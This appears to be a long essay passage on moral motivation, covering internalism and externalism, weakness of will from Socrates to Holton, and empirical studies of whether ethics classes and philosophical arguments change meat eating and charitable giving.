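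Sometimes the de dicto motive even looks like the better one. Hallvard Lillehammer imagined a father who discovers that his son is a murderer and knows that his son will be executed if he turns him in to the police. Suppose the father believes he ought to turn him in, and does. It would be strange to require a good father to want this for its own sake, and much more natural to think he does it because it is right. People who are unsure what is right also seem to need the de dicto motive. A doctor who cares about both fairness and saving lives, and doesn't know which should take priority when they conflict, may want very much to find out. Neither concern explains why she wants the correct answer.

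Antti Kauppinen thinks each side is right about a different mental state. *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (Kauppinen, 2013) distinguishes moral beliefs from moral intuitions, by which he means experiences in which something strikes a person as right or wrong. He thinks emotions make up these experiences, so intuitions motivate by their nature, even when they conflict with the person's beliefs. For example, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. Kauppinen guesses that handing Jim over just doesn't seem right to Huck.

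If that is correct, a change of moral belief can motivate someone in at least three ways. Someone who reads survivors' accounts of Hiroshima may feel strongly that the bombing was wrong, and that feeling may change both her opinion and her motives. Someone else may come to believe that an act has a property that any rational person would respond to. A third person may accept that an act is wrong without seeing this as something that should matter to her. Kauppinen calls this an opaque belief and thinks it will motivate only people who already want to do what is right as such (de dicto).

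### People who judge but do not care

Internalism is a claim about everyone who could make a moral judgment, so a single genuine exception would refute its unconditional forms. Both sides have therefore focused much of their effort on unusual people, real and imaginary.

Svavarsdóttir's example is Patrick, who seems to understand moral language and to draw moral conclusions sincerely, but shows no sign of caring whether he acts on them. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Internalists usually reply that Patrick is not really making moral judgements. He may be using "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", as an unrepentant criminal does when he wants a shorter sentence and tells the judge he knows he did wrong. Or they say he may have a moral motive so weak that it never shows in his behaviour.

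Either explanation could be true of a particular man. Svavarsdóttir argued that internalists have to rule out in advance the more obvious one, that he believes the act is wrong and doesn't care, and that they need a reason for doing so that doesn't already assume internalism. This seems right, and Wallace (2001) agreed in a comment on her paper. The example leaves internalists with the burden of proof, but it doesn't refute weak internalism, because imagining Patrick's behaviour doesn't show that he lacks even the faintest motive.

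Wallace pointed out that Patrick's indifference could also have two different explanations. He may accept that his duty to help persecuted strangers is a strong reason to help them, but be too depressed to care. In that case he fails to respond to a reason he acknowledges, which is a form of irrationality. Or he may agree that morality requires him to help but deny that this gives him any reason to do so. Wallace thought that in the second case Patrick might be mistaken about reasons, but need not be irrational or confused about what "morally required" means.

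Depression is a more familiar problem for internalists. Michael Stocker argued in the 1970s that tiredness, apathy and despair can take away a person's desire to pursue what is good while she still sees that it is good. A depressed mother may believe as firmly as ever that she ought to answer her daughter's letters, yet feel no motivation to do so. It is implausible that her moral beliefs disappear when she falls ill and return when she recovers. Cases like hers are good evidence against strong internalism and against any weak internalism that allows no exceptions. They are not evidence against conditional internalism, because its defenders count depression among the conditions that break the link between moral belief and motivation. Russ Shafer-Landau accepts much the same facts but calls himself an externalist.

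Some people also lose a moral motive while in good mental health. A woman might work for 20 years to help the sick and the poor because she thinks she ought to, then decide that she has done enough and stop wanting to do it, while still thinking that she ought to. Such a woman doesn't seem depressed, insincere or confused about the word "ought". Deferred internalists can say that her present judgement counts as a moral one because it is connected to earlier judgements that did motivate her. But a necessary connection between her belief today and a motive she had years ago gives no reason to expect her to act today.

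Clinical evidence about psychopaths may be no better a test than invented characters. Psychopaths often know what other people consider wrong and do it anyway, but some research suggests that they are worse than others at telling moral violations, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing the wrong clothes. If so, they may lack the ordinary concept of moral wrongness, and their indifference would show only that people can use moral words without being motivated.

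Adina Roskies therefore turned to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients score normally on many tests of intelligence and reasoning, and they make the same moral claims as other people, but they have particular trouble following social norms. They also lack the usual skin-conductance response (a slight change in sweating) to emotionally charged stimuli. Roskies took this as a sign that they have no motivation, and called them a "walking counterexample" to internalism.

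Roskies's critics have disputed nearly every part of this description. Some argue that the patients have lost moral concepts or are merely repeating what others think, and others that they do have some motivation. Skin conductance is also only indirect evidence of motivation, since people can want things calmly. Patients injured early in life can be violent, but those injured as adults generally are not. The adults' moral judgements may still motivate them a little, or they may just be acting out of habit. Roskies herself later called the evidence inconclusive, because nobody had yet run the best-designed tests of how these patients think and behave. The patients do show that people can lose much of their ability to act morally and still be able to reason about morality fairly well. This counts against the hope that reasoning will be enough, whether or not the patients still make real moral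 judgements.

Roskies also argued that conditional internalism escapes such cases by becoming trivial. If being practically rational means wanting to do what one judges best, then rational people want to do so by definition. Smith has an answer, since he gives an independent account of why someone who believes she would want to do something if she were fully rational should want to do it now. But his account is about what people should want and doesn't predict what they will want.

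Jesse Prinz thinks the evidence favours internalism because emotions motivate people and, he argues, moral judgements consist of emotions. Brain-imaging studies find emotional activity when people make moral judgements, but that would also happen if emotion merely accompanied the judgement. In another study he cites, participants read about two people who smoke marijuana. One says it is wrong but feels no guilt and does not mind others smoking. The other says it is not wrong but feels guilty and disapproves of others who smoke. Most participants decided that only the second really thinks it is wrong. This shows that people look for feeling when they decide what somebody really believes. They may be right to, but the study doesn't establish that moral belief without feeling is impossible.

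Philosophers are almost evenly divided between internalism and externalism. In the 2020 survey results in PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41% of 1,429 respondents accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39% externalism, while 12% were undecided and 6% found the question too unclear to answer. In a comparison of similar departments, internalism led by 35% to 30% in 2009, but externalism led by 33% to 30% in 2020. The survey question was only "internalism or externalism", so the results don't show how many internalists hold a version on which people can believe that something is right and be entirely unmoved.

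### If the correct view is far from what people want

Forethought argues that neither internalism nor externalism gives much reason for optimism if moral realism is true and the correct moral view is as strange as Forethought expects. If externalism is correct, everyone could accept the correct view and carry on as before. If internalism is correct, accepting the view would change what people want, so those who like their present lives have a reason not to learn it. Forethought suggests that both may already happen with charity. Some people resent being lectured about their duty to give, while others agree that they have this duty but don't give.

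Externalists think that the connection between moral judgement and motivation is contingent, but a contingent connection can still be very reliable. Brink suggested that it may rest on sympathy, which is widespread and deep in human nature. Peter Railton suggested that it may rest on people's wish to be able to justify their conduct from a more impartial standpoint. Externalism therefore allows that people could agree about what is good without acting on it. How likely this is depends on which desires connect people to morality, and on whether those desires would still motivate them if morality turned out to be very strange.

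Sympathy probably would not work nearly as well. It moves people to help a hungry child, but it may do little to motivate someone who has concluded from a long argument that the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with tiny circuits that feel content. That conclusion would probably be an opaque belief in Kauppinen's sense, with no intuition behind it, and would move only people who want to do what is right, whatever that is. Smith called this desire a fetish, but it would therefore be the most useful motive if the moral truth is strange. The direct concerns he preferred, such as Alice's concern for the poor, would not change when people discovered that truth.

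Hume wrote that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", and that only experience can teach us how a mind will respond to what it knows. His point applies more strongly to minds unlike our own. Even if aliens or AI systems were sure to discover the same moral truths as humans, they might not want to act on them.

The internalist half of the dilemma relies on people comparing the life they have now with the one they would lead if they knew better. Suppose that acting on some moral truth would leave a woman worse off by *c*, measured by what she wants now, and that believing it would give her a motive of strength *m*. If *m* is smaller than *c*, she will ignore the truth once she learns it, perhaps with some guilt. If *m* is larger, she will act on it, and learning it will have left her worse off by *c*. So she has most reason to avoid just those truths that would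 change what she does. Now suppose she already gives weight *d* to doing what is right, whatever it is. If learning the truth would lead her to act on it, learning it is worth *d* − *c* to her, and she will welcome it whenever *d* is larger than *c*. People with a strong enough de dicto motive thus escape both halves.

Avoiding the truth also takes some idea of what it is. A person who has no idea what morality requires cannot tell whether learning it would mean making sacrifices, and one who is fairly sure that it would mean large sacrifices already half believes it. One person can walk out of a lecture, but it is harder for a whole society to stay ignorant for centuries of something that many of its members have good evidence for. Under conditional internalism, however, a person who already holds a moral belief can still avoid being motivated by it. Smith's rational requirement forbids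 only holding the belief while lacking the desire, so she can remove the inconsistency either by acquiring the desire or by persuading herself that morality requires less than she thought.

The seriousness of the internalist half depends mainly on how large *m* is. In its short statement of the argument, Forethought supposes that moral beliefs might be "intrinsically highly motivating", which is more than most internalists claim. Weak internalists say only that *m* is greater than zero. If *m* is usually small, people have little to fear from learning what is right, but they will also do little about it. On the weak internalist view, a woman who sincerely believes that she should give a tenth of her income to charity must have some desire to give it, but she could want a new kitchen more.

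## Acting against one's own moral judgement

A woman who buys a new kitchen although she believes she should give to charity may not care about what she ought to do. Or she may care, but think that the kitchen matters more on balance. Or she may think that giving would be better, everything considered, and buy the kitchen anyway. Only the last case is weakness of will, which means acting freely and knowingly against one's own judgement about what is best. She makes the same purchase in all three cases, but only the weak-willed woman already wants to act differently.

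Acting against one's own judgement is puzzling when that judgement is an overall one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a man who eats chocolate mousse while judging that dry cereal would be healthier. His choice isn't puzzling, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert, but it would be if he thought the cereal was the better choice overall.

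Suppose Nadia concludes that eating meat is wrong and resolves to give it up. A month later, a friend offers her roast lamb or vegetable stew at dinner, and she takes the lamb. Philosophers explain what goes wrong in very different ways.

### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that no one freely does what they believe is worse. On this view, Nadia could not freely take the lamb while believing that the stew was the better choice. Socrates complains that most people think of knowledge as a slave that pleasure, love or fear can drag about. He first gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, so that "pleasure" and "good" name the same thing. Saying that someone knowingly does evil because pleasure overcomes him then means that he does evil because good overcomes him, which sounds absurd. Socrates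 concludes that such a person has accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good because he misjudged their sizes. Pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near, and Socrates proposes an "art of measurement" to correct the error.

On Socrates' account, Nadia overrated the lamb because it was in front of her, and when she took it, she thought it was the better choice. If he is right, anyone who fails to do what is good needs only more knowledge, because people never fail to act on the moral judgement they hold at the time.

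His argument relies heavily on there being only one kind of good. Nadia gave up meat for the sake of animals, not to spare herself pain later. If there are several kinds of good, the worse option can offer something the better one lacks, so it is no longer absurd for her to find the worse one more tempting.

R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion in the 1950s without assuming that pleasure is the only good. He thought that sincerely judging "I ought to do this" involves telling oneself to do it, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if he can. On his view, either Nadia couldn't resist the lamb, or by "I ought not to" she meant only that other people would say she ought not to. But J. L. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", and described a diner who takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert that has one for each guest,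 without snatching or losing control of himself.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle partly agrees with Socrates. He thinks it would be strange for people to act against knowledge they are using, but not against knowledge they merely have. Someone overcome by appetite has knowledge much as someone asleep, mad or drunk has it. Nadia still knows that eating meat is wrong, but may not have in mind that this dish contains meat. Even if she says that it does, she may be like a drunk man who talks without grasping what he says. Aristotle nevertheless holds that she acts willingly, but he thinks she lacks practical wisdom, which requires being able to act on what one knows.

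This fits a distracted guest, who might need only a reminder at the right moment, but it doesn't fit Nadia if she tells her neighbour that she shouldn't be eating this, means it, and takes another slice.

### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson was certain that people do sometimes act against their better judgement. In a paper of 1970 he tried to reconcile this with two other principles that he found plausible:

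1. If someone wants to do A more than B, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do A if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do A than B, then she wants to do A more than B.
3. People sometimes intentionally do B while judging that, all things considered, it would be better to do A.

Together, the first two seem to rule out the third. Davidson's solution was that a judgement about what is best "all things considered" is conditional, meaning that A is better in light of all the reasons I have considered. The second principle concerns the unconditional judgement that A is better, and a person can make the conditional judgement without making the unconditional one. Similarly, Hercule Poirot can see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is the murderer.

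So Nadia weighs the animals' suffering, the taste of the lamb and her host's feelings, and judges that in light of all this the stew is better. But on Davidson's view, as Tenenbaum explains, her unconditional conclusion is that the lamb is better. She does not contradict herself, but she is irrational, because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, that one should do what one judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to eat the lamb, but in her own view no adequate reason to eat it rather than the stew.

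Michael Bratman objected that some people do reach an unconditional judgement and still act against it. His example is Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped short of an unconditional judgement, yet Davidson's first two principles imply that he must have.

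The second principle seems the best one to give up. It goes well beyond weak internalism, since it requires the strength of people's desires to match their judgements. Alfred Mele argues that they often don't match, partly because rewards that seem close attract people more than their considered value warrants. This keeps Socrates's observation about nearness, but the lamb's nearness now distorts Nadia's desire for it rather than her opinion of it. Critics reply that if desires can depart far from judgements, weakness becomes hard to tell from compulsion. As a rough test, if Nadia would have taken the stew had a fellow vegetarian been watching, she was probably able to resist the lamb.

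### Holton on broken resolutions

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton (2003) defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat the contrary desires she expects to have later. He takes weakness of will to be, instead, the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to those desires. Some revisions are reasonable. For example, someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, may sensibly give up when thirst sets in.

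Holton contrasts two meat-eaters who both accept that they should stop. One keeps vowing to stop and failing. The other cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop and never will. Both act against their judgement, but Holton calls only the first weak-willed. Nadia is like the first, since she broke a resolution. Holton would call her weak-willed even if, as the lamb arrived, she persuaded herself that eating an animal already dead does no harm. She would then be acting in line with her judgement, so Davidson's definition would not apply to her. Alison McIntyre argues that this sort of rationalising is usually worse than giving in while staying clear about one's reasons.

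Holton at first claimed that his account captured what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will". Holton and May withdrew that claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2010), after running experiments on how people use the phrase. People were more inclined to apply it when someone acted against their own judgement, and also when someone broke a resolution, but neither was enough by itself.

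Resolutions are easy to break because a single lapse usually does little harm. A smoker may want to quit soon, yet always prefer to have one more cigarette first. If she acts on that preference every time, she never quits. Nadia can reason the same way about one dinner. Holton thinks people keep their resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. He cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie now or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies did far worse at waiting, even when they were looking at the reward for it. Those who managed to wait covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton also compared willpower to a muscle that tires with use, but psychologists have since come to doubt the evidence.

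### How much intentions change behaviour

Across many kinds of behaviour, the average correlation between people's intentions and what they do is 0.53, according to McDermott (2016). This probably overstates the influence of intentions, because people often intend to do what they already do out of habit. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore combined 47 experiments in which randomly chosen people received a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

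Webb and Sheeran included only experiments in which the treatment significantly changed intentions. They probably selected some in which chance had exaggerated that change, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. But some treatments may have affected behaviour directly, in which case the change in intentions had less effect on it than the 0.36 figure suggests. McDermott contrasts their finding with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, who found a weaker link in experiments on exercise. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review, still relies on the 0.36 figure, and adds that statistical simulations also suggest that changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee that their behaviour will change.

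Much of this research concerns health, where people who don't follow through mostly harm themselves. Meat eating is closer to a moral case. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute film that argues for plant-based eating on grounds of health, the environment and animal welfare. Immediately afterwards, 68% of viewers said they would eat less meat and animal products in the coming week, compared with 20% of people who had watched an unrelated talk.

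In a separate trial, the researchers asked people 12 days later what they had eaten, in a seemingly unconnected survey. Viewers of the film reported eating 0.33 ounces less a week than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.12 ounces less to 5.46 ounces more. The film changed intentions by 0.65 standard deviations, almost exactly Webb and Sheeran's average, but consumption by only 0.01. Even the most favourable end of the interval, 0.17 standard deviations, is less than half the 0.36 expected from their average.

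Another trial added pledges, target dates, a choice of strategies and a reminder email. Of those assigned to the film, 60% pledged to reduce or give up at least one animal product. The film group later reported eating 2.46 ounces less a week than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 33% of participants completed the final survey.

The trials don't establish that most of these viewers were weak-willed. The 68% and the 0.33 ounces come from different groups, and viewers may have told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Twelve days later, the film's viewers attached no more importance to animal welfare than the control group did. Nadia still holds her judgement at dinner, but many of the viewers may never have formed a lasting judgement to act against.

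### What narrows the gap

Nadia could decide in advance that if a host offers her meat, then she will ask for the vegetables. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. They may help with both Aristotle's problem and Holton's, because they specify which occasions count and leave her less to reconsider at the table. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests in 2006 and found that such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. This makes them the best-supported of the remedies. The strategies in the film trial did not noticeably help, though some, such as choosing one day a week to eat only plants, were much vaguer than an if-then plan.

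Commitment devices attach a penalty to giving in later, or make it impossible. They work because of how nearness affects desire, which the psychologist George Ainslie describes with hyperbolic discounting. In the usual formula, a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away has a present value of *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, the lamb is worth 40 to Nadia, and the satisfaction of finishing another month without meat is worth 100 but comes four days after the dinner. At the table, the lamb is worth 40 and the satisfaction only 20. Ten days earlier, they were worth about 3.6 and 6.7. At that point she prefers to skip the lamb, which is the choice she approves of, and she will want to bind herself to it if she can.

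Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a device of this kind on smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could pay their own money into an account for six months, and would lose it if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11% of those offered the account took it up, but the offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by three percentage points. That is a large effect if it came entirely from those who signed up. By contrast, people in the film trial faced no penalty for breaking their pledges.

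Changing the default, or what is within easy reach, demands even less of people. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that far more employees of an American company saved for retirement once it enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)* describes a trial in which some of the 115 volunteers received four weeks of free meat substitutes, along with recipes and information, and the rest received no help. The volunteers had been eating about 130 grams of meat a day, and the help cut this by 63 grams relative to the control group. Four weeks after the free food ended, the reduction was still 39 grams. The volunteers kept their own food diaries and presumably knew what the researchers hoped for, so the true effect may be smaller. Defaults also influence people who don't care either way, so their success doesn't show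 that weakness of will was the problem.

### Whether weakness matters in the long run

Unlike most obstacles to a good future, weakness of will is one that the people affected want to overcome. Someone who eats meat against her own judgement can vote for a law against factory farming, and someone who keeps failing to give to charity can tell her bank to send a tenth of her salary on payday. One decision, made when she isn't tempted, can then replace hundreds of difficult ones. A person who doesn't care about animals or the poor has no such reason to bind himself. Over centuries, as institutions and technology give people better ways to commit themselves, weakness should account for less of the gap between moral belief and action, and indifference for more. This is an inference from how commitment works, and small trials on smoking and diet can't test it.

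It also assumes that people will use the means they have, but 89% of the smokers turned the account down. Holton's cheerful meat-eater would turn down any such offer, since he has no intention to protect. Societies can also reason like the smoker. Putting off a costly reform for one more year usually does little harm, so each year a parliament can prefer to start the following year. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit have extended the idea of weakness of will to groups, and a group may have nobody outside it to hold it to its decisions. For example, a parliament that bans factory farming can repeal the ban, so the law would bind it much less firmly than it would bind Nadia.

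A society could keep itself from acting against its moral judgement by making some decisions irreversible, but this would lock in its mistakes too. Huckleberry Finn believed he ought to turn in Jim, who had escaped from slavery, but he couldn't bring himself to do it. A reliable enough commitment device would have made him hand Jim over.

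## How ethical study and moral arguments change behaviour

If careful thought about ethics makes people behave better, then ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this by surveying 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) reports that 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

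About 40% of ethicists did not rate eating meat as bad, so in principle everyone who had eaten it could come from that group, and these figures don't show that ethicists are hypocrites. Comparing ethicists with professors outside philosophy is more informative. Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely to condemn eating meat, but only 8 points less likely to have eaten it at dinner. The survey was too small to measure the 8-point difference well, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.5 points less likely to 2.2 points more likely. Asked about the whole week, 27% of ethicists reported no meals with mammal meat, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors. Ethicists may well eat somewhat less meat than professors in other fields, but the difference is much smaller than their opinions would lead one to expect.

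### Ethicists' conduct in general

Schwitzgebel and Rust also studied behaviour other than eating meat, using evidence beyond professors' self-reports. They sent professors emails that seemed to come from students, looked up voting records, counted the cups that audiences left behind at conferences, and checked how often obscure ethics books had gone missing from university libraries. Across 17 pooled measures, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. The interval is narrow partly because there were so many emails and cups, but the two groups' rates were also close when every measure had equal weight, at 30.1% and 31.0%.

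Ethicists' conduct matched their stated views about as well as that of other philosophers and other professors. The average correlation between views and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries for *The moral behavior of ethics professors* and found similar results. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists had stronger moral attitudes but did not behave better or live up to their attitudes more consistently. The exception was meat, since ethicists were more likely than their colleagues to be vegetarian. One exception among many comparisons could be chance, but the American figures for a whole week of meals lean the same way. Sneddon (2020) assessed twelve psychological explanations of why reflection might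 motivate people on this subject and not on others, and judged three plausible.

All of these studies have serious limits. Much of the evidence comes from professors' own reports, and 56% of the American philosophers, ethicists or not, gave at least one suspicious answer. The studies mostly measure small acts, and the 17 measures leave out things like how gently ethicists speak to their children. *Ethicists should look less ethical* objects that research in ethics aims to change our understanding of ethics, so successful ethicists should break some commonly held norms. This might excuse an ethicist for rarely phoning his mother, but it doesn't excuse ethicists who break their own norms, such as those who eat meat despite condemning it.

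The most important gap is that nobody measured the same people before they took up ethics. The subject might attract people who worry about their own conduct because it is poor, and studying it might have improved their conduct to average. Other philosophers usually took some ethics courses as students too, so comparing them with ethicists tests whether studying a lot of ethics has a different effect from studying a little. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors may have made whatever changes philosophy was going to inspire in them when they were still undergraduates.

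Some ethicists may also not see their work as a guide to life. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schwitzgebel (2013) imagines one who teaches Peter Singer's defence of vegetarianism, accepts it, and then goes to the cafeteria for a cheeseburger. She tells a student that her job is to assess arguments, and that it would be unfair to hold her to a higher standard than her colleagues in other fields. Schwitzgebel has also proposed that conformity guides much moral behaviour. If so, changing one professor's opinion will do little while her colleagues still eat meat, but changing the opinions of a whole classroom might do more.

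### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

Experiments can compare students' behaviour before and after they study a moral question. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups read James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", which argues that the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The rest read an essay by Singer on giving to charity. Each group discussed its topic for 50 minutes, and students could watch a related video at home. About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups.

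The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone would study them. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a later, similar test with 730 students, all of whom studied meat ethics. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. This time the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, which they compared with receipts for 226 students outside the courses.

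The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat. Even keen meat-eaters buy drinks and snacks without meat, so the researchers looked separately at purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger.

| Group | All purchases, before and after | Purchases of $4.99 or more, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 study, meat ethics | 28%, 25% | 52%, 45% |
| 2020 study, charity ethics | 28%, 29% | 52%, 52% |
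| 2023 study, meat ethics | 30%, 23% | 51%, 42% |
| 2023 study, students outside the courses | 31%, 30% | 52%, 53% |

Schwitzgebel had predicted that the classes would have no detectable effect on purchases, while Singer and Cokelet had predicted a substantial one. In *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021), Schwitzgebel admits he worried that the original result might be a fluke. The results are more credible because one of the researchers expected to find no effect and because they were replicated.

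These results still call for some caution. The receipts cover a minority of students and only some campus restaurants. They show the share of purchases that included meat, not how much meat students ate, and a student who replaces a burger with crisps and a chocolate bar counts as having bought less meat. The researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random in the original study, and the outside students in the replication had not signed up for a philosophy course. A separate test with $10 restaurant vouchers found no effect, with 10% of students in each condition using them for a meatless meal. But students redeemed only a third of the vouchers, and the result is compatible with a difference of about six percentage points either way.

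Hardly any students became vegetarian. The researchers in the 2020 study checked every purchase by 38 students who rarely bought meat after the class, and found one who had apparently given up meat. Many students seem to have cut back a little instead.

The replication also tested whether the argument was effective without upsetting images. Half the students saw an 11-minute film with factory-farm footage at the start of their discussion. They were no more likely than the others to condemn eating meat, but meat fell from 30% to 21% of their purchases, compared with 30% to 25% among those who saw no film. The smaller fall is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant for purchases of $4.99 or more. So reading and discussion probably have some effect without the film, but the evidence is weak. All the teaching assistants who led the original discussions of meat were vegetarians,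 but most in the replication were not, and the non-vegetarians' students also bought less meat.

### How much of the change came from belief

Changes of opinion seem to explain little of the change in what students bought. In the replication, 20% of purchases contained meat among students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 26% among those who did not. Even if their opinions caused all of that six-point difference, having 17% more students agree after the class than before it would reduce meat purchases by only about one percentage point, whereas the actual fall was about seven.

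This calculation is rough, because students who already thought eating meat was wrong may have come to think so more firmly. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues also suspect other causes. Some students may have made a definite plan to act on a belief they already had, which would narrow the gap between intention and behaviour. Others may have found ham less appealing, or noticed that their classmates took vegetarianism seriously.

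Social influence seems to have affected whether students took a pledge that the replication offered at the end of each discussion. After the teaching assistant had left the room, students could anonymously promise to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did so, but the rate ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. One teaching assistant reported that before she could leave, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

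Moral teaching can also fail or even backfire. In the 2020 study, some students read Singer's argument that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards, they were less inclined to give up expensive luxuries than the students who had read about meat. They may have resented the challenge, or better understood how much Singer wanted them to give up.

### Arguments for giving to charity

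Experiments on charity have mostly used short texts and small sums. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) reports the choices of 975 American adults who had a chance of winning $100 and decided beforehand how much of it to give to an effective poverty charity. Some first read an argument based on Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. They also read that people evolved to care more about those nearby, and that this is no reason to ignore distant children. Others saw an appeal about a girl in Chad named Aisha. The average pledge was $35.66 with no appeal, $41.83 after the argument and $45.51 after the appeal about Aisha. Combining the two appeals had no clear advantage over either alone.

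The evidence that the argument worked is rather weak. Lindauer and his colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction, and the 95% confidence interval for the argument's effect just includes zero. Both appeals also opened with the same paragraph on malnutrition and disease among poor children, and the control group did not see this paragraph. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the facts.

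Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) reported an early experiment in which a story increased charitable giving and an argument had no detectable effect. McVey had expected stories to work better than arguments. The story described how a charity helped free ten-year-old Mamtha and her family from slavery in a sand mine. The argument used numbered premises to conclude that it is wrong not to give. Schwitzgebel (2022) explains in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments* that participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and chose how much of it to donate. Those who read the argument gave about $4, as did a control group who read part of a physics textbook. Those who read the story gave about $5, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

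Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) tested more stories and arguments in *Engaging Charitable Giving*. Across four experiments, all of the stories and some of the arguments tended to raise donations by about $1.

The arguments that failed may not have been very good. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize for one that worked. As Schwitzgebel recounts in Nautilus, they tested 20 entries on about 2,500 people, then retested the best five. Readers of these five gave, on average, between $3.32 and $3.98 out of $10, compared with $2.58 for people who read a science text. The final round used new participants, so the result can't be due merely to picking arguments that had done well by chance in the first.

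In the winning entry, Singer and Lindauer explain that a $25 donation can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and ask readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight. They argue that most would pay at least $25,000 if they could, and that the suffering of a poor child abroad must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of one's own child.

*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* (Brodie, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, 2,161 people read either a control text or one of five promising arguments, and the arguments raised donations by about $1. This study appears to be the final round of the contest, since the design and the numbers of participants match, so it shouldn't count as further confirmation. The other study gave each of 8,982 people one of 90 arguments. Arguments did better if they mentioned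 children, described the specific impact of a donation, or stressed that a small sacrifice could do a lot of good. Answering objections, citing experts or religion, and appealing to the reader's self-interest helped less.

### Why some arguments fail

The results conflict much less than they seem to, because the arguments differed. The one that failed when tested against Mamtha's story was fairly abstract and included the claim that not giving was morally wrong. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's account, Lindauer suggested that people might have reacted against being scolded, and against added passages about fancy dinners and concert tickets. The trachoma argument includes a specific disease, a specific price, and an invitation to readers to picture their own child going blind.

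Some of the earlier experiments, with roughly 200 to 300 people per group, may also have been too small. Donations have a standard deviation of about $3, so an experiment with 250 people per group would miss a true effect of 50 cents about half the time. Chance can also make an argument look more effective than it is. In an early analysis of 90 arguments, *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) reported that readers of the best one gave $4.88 on average, compared with $3.40 for the rest. That argument was adapted from the text Lindauer and colleagues had used. Each argument had about 100 readers, so even if all 90 were equally good, the highest average would be about 75 cents above the overall average by chance. The best argument is probably better than average, but by less than the observed difference of $1.48.

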